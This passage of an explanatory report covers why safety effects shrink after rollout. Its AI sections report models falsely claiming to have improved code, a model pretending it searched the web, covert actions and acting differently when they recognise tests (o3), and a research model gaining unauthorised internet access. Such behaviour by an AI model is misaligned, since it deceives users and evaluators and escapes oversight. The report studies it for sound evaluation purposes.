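| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The last row comes from a separate OpenAI test using conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. In a typical failure, the model falsely claims to have improved a user's code. OpenAI warns that the percentages are not directly comparable because the two kinds of test use different methods. It also does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller in the chats. The training may work best in situations that look like tests. Everyday false claims may also have other causes, such as a model not checking its work, which rules against scheming would do less to fix.

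Rare but serious failures remained after the training, and an average of 0.4% does not show where they occurred. If all 26 evaluations count equally, o3 could have acted covertly 0.4% of the time in each, or about 10% of the time in one and never in the others. A developer would want to know if it was the second pattern, because that would mean the training had missed a particular kind of situation. These rates do not predict how often the model deceives ordinary users, since the researchers designed the environments to elicit covert actions.

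### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. Unlike the novelty effect, which may have reduced the third brake light's benefit over time, evaluation awareness can make the same model behave differently in a test and in use on the same day. It most closely resembles site selection bias, with tests in place of the first sites.

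Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they act, and the released o3 occasionally wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment". To find out whether such remarks affected behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Removing the remarks made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions less common, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. Models also recognised tests more often after the anti-scheming training, so some of the measured improvement may not carry over to real use.

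A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of the tests it recognises and 15% of those it doesn't. If it recognises one test in five, its overall rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15%, or 13%. If training raises recognition to four tests in five and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 7%. The developer would report that covert actions had nearly halved, but the model would be as deceptive in real use as before.

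Greater awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 13% to 0.4%. Even if o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognised, the share it failed to recognise would have to shrink by a factor of about 32, for example from 80% to 2.5%. The training could also have changed how o3 behaves in tests it recognises, which would improve the score even if it recognised no more of them. The edited reasoning shows that awareness matters, but not how much of the 97% fall it accounts for.

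The problem can also arise without anti-scheming training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied an earlier stage of o3's development, when OpenAI was training it to solve harder tasks and had not begun any safety training. The share of safety tests in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share in ability tests stayed at zero. A set of safety tests can therefore become less informative as models improve, even if nobody trains on it.

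However, awareness does not always go with good behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. They compared o3 late in that early training with the version OpenAI released. In the knowledge test where a high score had a downside, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. That drop in metagaming may be real, or the model may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which.

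Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. In that case, a safety measure's first result could understate how well it works.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. It also distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. The effect of awareness in o3 may not be typical of other models.

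Counting remarks misses any recognition a model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple statistical tool could tell which was which more than 70% of the time at the most informative layer of each model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, which could partly reflect differences in wording. It does not show that they behave differently as a result.

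### Comparing tests with real conversations

Most conventional tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

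These figures describe what a model can recognise when asked. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test much less often, in 1.2% of runs for one group of alignment tests, 26.8% for another, and 0.018% of real conversations. Since a model can recognise far more than it mentions, the lack of a mention shouldn't be treated as proof that a test was realistic.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic by using real conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the model's release, the same grader counted them in real traffic, so the researchers could check their forecasts. All three of their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

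When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasting method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates hardly changed.

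The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the system they used to generate the replies and the public one. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two systems had matched. Artificial questions cannot explain the error, because the questions came from real users.

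Another developer has since adopted a similar check. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model mentioned being in a test about as often in its developer's safety tests as in ordinary use, except in a test of jailbreaks. This is reassuring evidence that the other tests were realistic, although the developer also warns against reading too much into a model's silence.

### The same model in a different setting

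Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, calls it several times or divides up its work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much scaffolds change measured safety. He gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

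One scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. Another has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model work on each separately, and combines the results. The table shows the share of safe answers when each model answered directly, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

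| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras had built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. With that model's results excluded, the drop was 5.6 points.

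Larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. On sycophancy, map-reduce had almost no average effect (+0.4 points), but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. On the bias benchmark, the critic raised the share of correct answers from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage did not contain enough information to answer the question, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. In a related experiment, stronger instructions to look for bias made models answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer, which may explain the drop.

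Part of the map-reduce result comes from the benchmarks' question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that worked on the separate parts rarely included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

He also compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these gaps are not evidence that the models became safer. But with gaps this large, a company could record a larger improvement by changing its test format than many safety measures achieve.

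None of these benchmarks measures scheming, so we can't predict from the study whether the anti-scheming training would have less effect inside a scaffold. But the results make it risky to assume that the effect would stay the same, or even that any change would be for the worse.

### What zero incidents can show

Monitoring a model during real work avoids the need to invent realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since the company restored limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI did not say how many sessions this covered, so readers cannot work out an upper limit on the rate of such events.

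Suppose each session has the same small chance p of a serious event, and sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no event in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier for the classifier tests.

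| Sessions without an event | 95% upper limit | Events per million sessions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A thousand sessions without a serious event are compatible with as many as 3,000 serious events in the next million. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero.

A clean record is also weak evidence of improvement if events were already rare. If one in 1,000 sessions had an event before the new safeguards, and the safeguards did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no events in 1,000 sessions. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 sessions would be about 5%.

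Detecting the rarest failures takes more data than most tests can supply. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

In a limited rollout, the sessions may not be independent. If 1,000 sessions come from 20 engineers who each repeat one kind of task, and the model either always handles a given task safely or always fails at it, the sessions provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 15% instead of 0.3%. Employees may also use the model for different work than later users do, so even a correct limit for internal use may not apply to the public.

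The upper limit also depends on how many events the monitoring detects. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The finding is a reason to ask how much the monitoring would have caught in the limited deployment, though it does not show that anything was missed.

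The rate may not stay constant either. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic often varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models and other settings during that time, which may explain some of the variation. Several quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence about later months, when users, tasks and settings may all have changed.

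The July safeguards had not necessarily stopped working by September, though two events that month might suggest they had. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an internal research model gained unauthorised internet access during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after strengthening its defences, according to The Straits Times.

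OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. OpenAI said that Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

Neither event shows that the July safeguards decayed. The July statement was about limited use inside the company, whereas the incident happened in a training run and the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra followed tests before a public release. To show decay, OpenAI would need a later count from the same model doing the same kind of work, with monitoring at least as good as before.

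## How to measure a staged rollout

A later count is comparable with an early one only if someone planned the comparison in advance, starting with the choice of the first sites. In most of the cases so far, the first sites were unusual and other things also differed, so it is hard to say how much the choice of sites contributed to the decline. A programme of letters about household electricity, though unrelated to safety, separates the effect of site selection from the other causes much more clearly.

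### The first ten sites and the next 101

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studies letters that the company Opower sends to households on behalf of their electricity suppliers. Each letter compares a household's energy use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gives tips for reducing it. By February 2013, the programme had been tested in 111 randomised trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households.

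Most other causes of shrinkage hardly apply here. Every site had a random control group, so a general trend cannot explain the results. Only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, and the letters were nearly the same everywhere. Allcott counted only the first year at each site, so fading in later years did not affect the results. The first ten sites included 508,000 households, so their results are unlikely to be due to luck.

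In those ten sites, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. In the next 101, the average reduction was 1.26%.

Allcott tested whether household data could have predicted the lower savings at the later sites. When he reweighted the early households to resemble the later ones, the prediction was still 0.41 percentage points too high. A second method, which assumed that savings vary linearly with each household characteristic, was 0.66 points too high, which was worse than making no adjustment. Homes with electric heating had saved about one point more than others in the early sites, and the later sites had three times as many such homes, so this method predicted larger savings there. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

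Part of the selection was deliberate. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who can save more, and added other customers later. Within a utility, each new group of customers saved an average of 0.09 points less than the group before it.

The differences between utilities were mostly unintentional. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, and nobody knew where the letters would work best. But utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more willing to join, and their customers also responded more. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for the early results, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to the company's letters. Large utilities, by contrast, were more likely to join even though their customers seem to have saved slightly less.

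These measured characteristics explain just under a third of the decline from earlier to later utilities. Allcott suspects unmeasured differences between the utilities explain much of the rest. Changes over the years, such as more efficient appliances, could also have reduced savings everywhere, and start dates alone aren't enough to distinguish this effect from differences between the utilities.

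Site selection can cause more harm in medicine. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s that tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After they showed a benefit, use of the operation nearly doubled. A later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Some patients there might have done better with drugs.

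### Calculating the bias

Let p be a site's chance of adopting the measure early and τ the measure's effect there. Sites with a higher p appear more often among the early adopters, so the average effect among adopters is E[pτ]/E[p], where E means the average over all sites. The covariance of p and τ is E[pτ] − E[p]E[τ]. Subtracting the true average effect, E[τ], from the adopters' average therefore gives:

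site selection bias = Cov(p, τ) / E[p]

Suppose a measure reduces accidents by 3% in half the sites and by 1% in the other half. Sites in the first half have a 0.8 chance of adopting early, and sites in the second half have a 0.2 chance. Early adopters then average a 2.6% reduction, while all sites average 2%. The bias of 0.6 percentage points equals the covariance between a site's reduction and its chance of adopting early (0.3), divided by the average chance (0.5).

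If adoption later rises to 100% in the first half and 60% in the second, the adopters' average falls to 2.25%. Once every site has joined, the average is 2%. The measured benefit shrinks both times, even though the measure's effect at each site hasn't changed.

The number of sites does not appear in the formula, so a study of 1,000 early adopters would still give an average of about 2.6%, but with a narrower confidence interval. In the Opower data, the average for the first ten sites differed from the average for all 111 by about 0.4 points, compared with a typical difference of about 0.14 points for ten sites drawn at random.

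The covariance can also be negative. An organisation willing to test a new programme may already have several good ones, which leave less for the new one to improve. Results from such adopters underestimate the effect for everyone else.

### Choosing who goes first and who waits

The direct remedy is to draw the first sites at random from all the sites that will eventually get the measure. Every site then has the same p, so the covariance is zero. The organiser can also group the sites by size or region and draw some from each group, which makes an unrepresentative draw less likely.

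Getting the chosen sites to take part is difficult. Evaluators of an American job training programme hoped to select sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed. A company can require sites it owns to take part, but a ministry that needs volunteers may have to spend extra time and money persuading reluctant sites. Otherwise, the sample will again be self-selected.

Evaluators need a control group even when they choose sites at random, because without one the estimate would include the general trend. They should not give up controls to cover more sites. Allcott found that randomised results from other utilities predicted a site's effect better than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself.

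In a stepped-wedge design, such as that of the Norwegian checklist trial, sites adopt the measure in random order, usually in batches on fixed dates, until all of them have it. Those still waiting serve as controls. Because the order is random, sites that have just had an unlucky year are no more likely than others to go first, so regression to the mean affects both groups equally.

The design slows the rollout, and waiting sites may adopt similar practices on their own, as English intensive care units did. More sites have the measure in later months, so if accidents are falling everywhere, an analyst who simply compares all months with and without the measure will attribute the general decline to the measure. The analyst has to compare sites within the same month instead. If the effect might fade, the analyst should also estimate it separately for sites that have just joined and sites that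 joined long ago.

Once the last batch joins, no control group is left. A holdout keeps some randomly chosen people or sites without the measure for longer, so evaluators can still tell a fading effect from a change in the general trend. Holdouts were easy for Opower, because it only had to leave some households off a mailing list. In a safety programme, people in the holdout go without protection that probably works, so the organiser should set the holdout's end date in advance.

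A very small holdout leaves fewer people without the safety measure, but it can be too small to be useful. If a holdout would normally have 25 accidents a year, chance alone makes the count vary by about 5, or 20%. With a holdout that small, you can't tell whether a 20% benefit has fallen to 10%, however large the main group is.

### Measuring the winner

An organiser who tests several versions and adopts the best can avoid the winner's curse by measuring that version again with new data. If new data are unavailable, the organiser can choose with half of the existing data and measure with the other half. The estimate is then unbiased, but the choice is less reliable.

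Berman and colleagues calculate the expected loss from choosing the worse of two versions:

expected loss = Δ × Φ(−Δ / (σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)))

Δ is the true difference between the versions, σ is the standard deviation of individual results, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who tried each version. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. Here, that probability is the chance of a wrong choice. If Δ is a fifth of σ and 50 people try each version, the chance is 16% with all the data and 24% with half of it.

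The loss depends only on which version the organiser adopts. Suppose the version with the highest score gets 12 but has a true value of 8, and the best version has a true value of 9. The score is 4 too high, but adopting that version instead of the best one loses only 1. Correcting the score to 8 makes the forecast accurate but leaves the loss at 1. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the version with the highest uncorrected score gave the smallest losses.

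A correction helps when the organiser has to compare the winner with something outside the test, such as its price. If the version above costs the equivalent of 10, an organiser who relied on the uncorrected score of 12 would pay 10 for something worth 8. Even in such cases, some corrections add so much noise that the organiser can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing measure.

The best correction depends on how different the versions are. When they were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates. It involves choosing a version with one half of the data and measuring it with the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. When the versions differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected score was accurate enough, because the better version nearly always scored higher without help from chance.

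Shrinkage uses all the data for both the choice and the estimate. It pulls each score toward the average of all versions, as the empirical Bayes method did for accident sites. Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation based on a commercial testing platform, where 82% of new versions had no effect. In that simulation, shrinkage gave the smallest typical errors when there were few versions to compare. But it understates the effect of a version that really is far better than the rest, and it cannot correct an error that all the versions share, such as one caused by running the pilot in unusually favourable sites.

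Splitting the data is not enough when a statistical model has to fill in results that nobody observed. This can happen if a company uses pilot data to decide which version each site should get, then uses a model to estimate how well the other sites would have done. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that sends refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. They built the simulation so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22 to 75% found in published studies of real refugees.

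A second model trained on separate data can make the same systematic errors as the first, such as treating rare kinds of people as more average than they are. A policy that exploits those errors then scores well on both models. A sounder check uses people who were randomly assigned to cities and whose results were not used to design the policy. It counts only those sent where the policy would have sent them, with weights that account for how likely that assignment was. With ten equally likely cities, only about one person in ten counts, so this check needs far more data.

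Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* used models to estimate such gains. This does not show that refugee matching fails. To establish the gains properly, one group of researchers re-estimated them without a model after seeing the criticism.

### When to look at the results

An organiser who checks every month and stops at the first good result will tend to overstate the benefit, as the simulated drug trials did, and is also more likely to adopt a measure that doesn't work. If a measure has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold (a z value of 1.96) will wrongly find one 5% of the time. If the organiser tests the accumulating data five times at even intervals, the chance of at least one such error is about 14%.

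Setting one date for the analysis avoids the problem but may keep a valuable measure from people who need it. As a compromise, statistical limits allow early looks but require stronger evidence at each one. Under one common rule, a rollout with a single look halfway through stops early only if z exceeds 2.80, and the threshold at the end is 1.98. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

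These limits do not make the estimated effect size accurate. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically have found a 43% reduction. Large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule did not affect the size of the gap.

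The comparison probably exaggerates the error somewhat. Full-length trials are those that did not have very good early results, so excluding the stopped trials slightly understates the benefit. The true effect probably lies between the two groups' results, but closer to those of the full-length trials, which had more data.

An organiser can reasonably set a lower threshold for stopping a rollout because of harm than because of benefit, since stopping too soon delays a useful measure, while continuing a harmful one injures people.

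### From volunteers to everyone else

Sometimes only volunteers will take part, so the organiser cannot choose the first sites at random. The organiser can still reweight the volunteers' results to help forecast results at other sites.

*Estimating Causal Impacts of Scaling a Voluntary Policy Intervention* (Degtiar and Finucane, 2023) develops a method for Comprehensive Primary Care Plus, an American health programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. Doctors' practices in selected regions could volunteer, and evaluators compared those that did with similar practices nearby. The government wanted to know what would happen if it made the same voluntary offer nationwide.

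The method first uses the original regions to estimate w(x), the chance that a practice with characteristics x will volunteer. It then estimates τ(x), the programme's effect on such a practice. The forecast is a weighted average over all the practices that would get the offer:

forecast = Σ w(x)τ(x) / Σ w(x)

In an invented example, the programme improves care by 4% in large practices and 1% in small ones. Volunteers include 60% of large practices but only 10% of small ones. In the first regions 40% of practices are large, compared with 20% nationwide.

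| Group | Share of large practices | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the first regions | 80% | 3.4% |
| Expected volunteers nationwide | 60% | 2.8% |
| All practices nationwide | 20% | 1.6% |

The formula gives the middle figure, 2.8%. Weighting every practice equally gives 1.6%, which is closer to what a government should expect if it makes the programme compulsory.

These forecasts assume that practices with the same measured characteristics would benefit equally, whether or not they were in the original programme. If the few small practices that volunteered had unusually energetic managers, 1% is too high for other small practices, and reweighting by size cannot correct it. Nobody can test this assumption with the volunteers' data, because it concerns practices that never had the programme. The method also assumes that the same characteristics would lead practices elsewhere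 to volunteer. Degtiar and Finucane's intervals include uncertainty about who will volunteer, but they do not cover a failure of either assumption.

Allcott had household data from ten Opower sites and could check his predictions against 101 others, but both of his adjustments still left the forecast far too high. An organiser who reweights volunteers' results should therefore also report how the forecast would change if non-volunteers benefited, say, half as much as similar volunteers.

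### When a representative pilot chooses worse

A small pilot may work better if its sample does not represent the eventual users. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, modelled a pilot that leads to a larger trial only if its result is statistically significant. The larger trial then determines whether the measure goes into general use, so the pilot's result is used to choose what to study further, not as a forecast.

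The main risk of a very small pilot is missing a measure that works. Suppose the effect is twice as large in the most promising sites as in the average site, and a pilot run only in the promising sites would have an expected z value of 2. That pilot has about a 52% chance of passing the threshold of 1.96. A representative pilot of the same size would have an expected z value of 1 and only a 17% chance of passing, so the organiser would usually abandon a good measure.

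Li and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, the best pilot in their model samples only one type of site. The best type has a large expected effect, predicts the effect in the whole population well, and is cheap to recruit. If the effect is likely to be the same everywhere, the best sites are the cheapest to recruit. With a very large budget, chance errors become negligible and the best pilot is representative, because an unrepresentative one would sometimes lead to the approval of measures that help the sampled sites but harm the population as a whole.

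To see whether these sample sizes are realistic, they simulated a pilot for a real American trial that taught 6,320 lower-achieving pupils that ability can grow with effort. They divided schools into six types by academic level and by how supportive pupils were of each other. When the pilot had fewer than 323 pupils, the best design used only the most promising type of school. A representative pilot beat that design with more than 823 pupils, and was close to the best possible design with more than about 2,000.

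These thresholds depend on assumptions about how much the effect varies between schools. The model also leaves out the fixed cost of gaining access to each type of school and assumes that the next step depends only on statistical significance. Most importantly, the larger trial in the simulation is representative, so it can screen out a measure that works only in promising schools. An organiser who goes straight from a small, targeted pilot to general use lacks that safeguard.

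### A rollout over 40 warehouses

The following invented example combines these methods. A company with 40 warehouses wants to fit its forklift trucks with a device that warns drivers about nearby people and vehicles. Each warehouse has about 80 collisions a year, and the device will pay for itself if it prevents at least 8% of them.

Before fitting any devices, the company defines a collision in writing as any impact above a set force, measured by sensors that all the trucks already carry. It also fixes the analysis dates and the thresholds for stopping. It then picks the four busiest warehouses for a pilot and puts the other 36 in random order.

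| Months | Pilot (4 sites) | Group A (12 sites) | Group B (12 sites) | Group C (12 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Three versions tested | No device | No device | No device |
| 7 to 12 | Best version | Best version | No device | No device |
| 13 to 18 | Best version | Best version | Best version | No device |
| 19 to 24 | Best version | Best version | Best version | Best version |

In the pilot, each truck randomly gets one of three versions of the device or no device. Trucks with the three versions have 30%, 22% and 17% fewer collisions than trucks without a device. The company adopts the first version but does not use the 30% as a forecast, because it is the best of three noisy results and comes from four hand-picked sites.

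By month 12, collisions have fallen by 22% in group A and by 5% in the 24 waiting warehouses, compared with the previous year. Without the device, collisions in group A would have been at about 95% of their old level. They are at 78%, which is a reduction of 18% from that expected level.

Suppose chance and local events make a single warehouse's change vary by about 20 percentage points. The 17-point difference between the groups then has a standard error of 20 × √(1/12 + 1/24), or about 7 points, which gives a z of 2.4. This passes the ordinary threshold of 1.96 but not the early limit of 2.80, so group C keeps waiting.

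Over the next six months, groups A and B together have 10% fewer collisions than expected from group C's results. The fall from 18% to 10% could easily be chance rather than a fading effect, because the difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 9. The average reduction over both periods is 14%, with a standard error of about 5.5 points and a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 25%. This passes the final threshold, so group C gets the device. The device probably prevents the 8% of collisions needed to cover its cost, but the company still can't be sure.

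In months 19 to 24, the company can compare group C, where the device is new, with group A, where drivers have had it for a year. With 12 warehouses in each group, this comparison can reliably detect only a difference of more than about 16 points, which is larger than the whole estimated effect, so the company also records how quickly drivers brake after a warning. That measurement is much more precise because there are thousands of warnings a month. If drivers in group A brake as quickly as those in group C, they have probably not learned to ignore the device.

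Managers will want results for their own warehouses, and these need to be shrunk toward the average across warehouses. Suppose one warehouse has 45% fewer collisions over six months, with a standard error of 20 points, and the device's true effect varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 5 points. That result is 31 points above the average effect of 14%, but only 5² / (5² + 20²), or about 6%, of the gap is likely to be real. The best estimate of the device's effect there is 14% plus 6% of 31 points, or about 16%.

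The 14% effect is for only the 36 warehouses that joined the rollout in random order. The four pilot sites are a tenth of the company's 40 warehouses, so if the effect there were anywhere from zero to 30%, the company-wide average would still be between about 13% and 16%.
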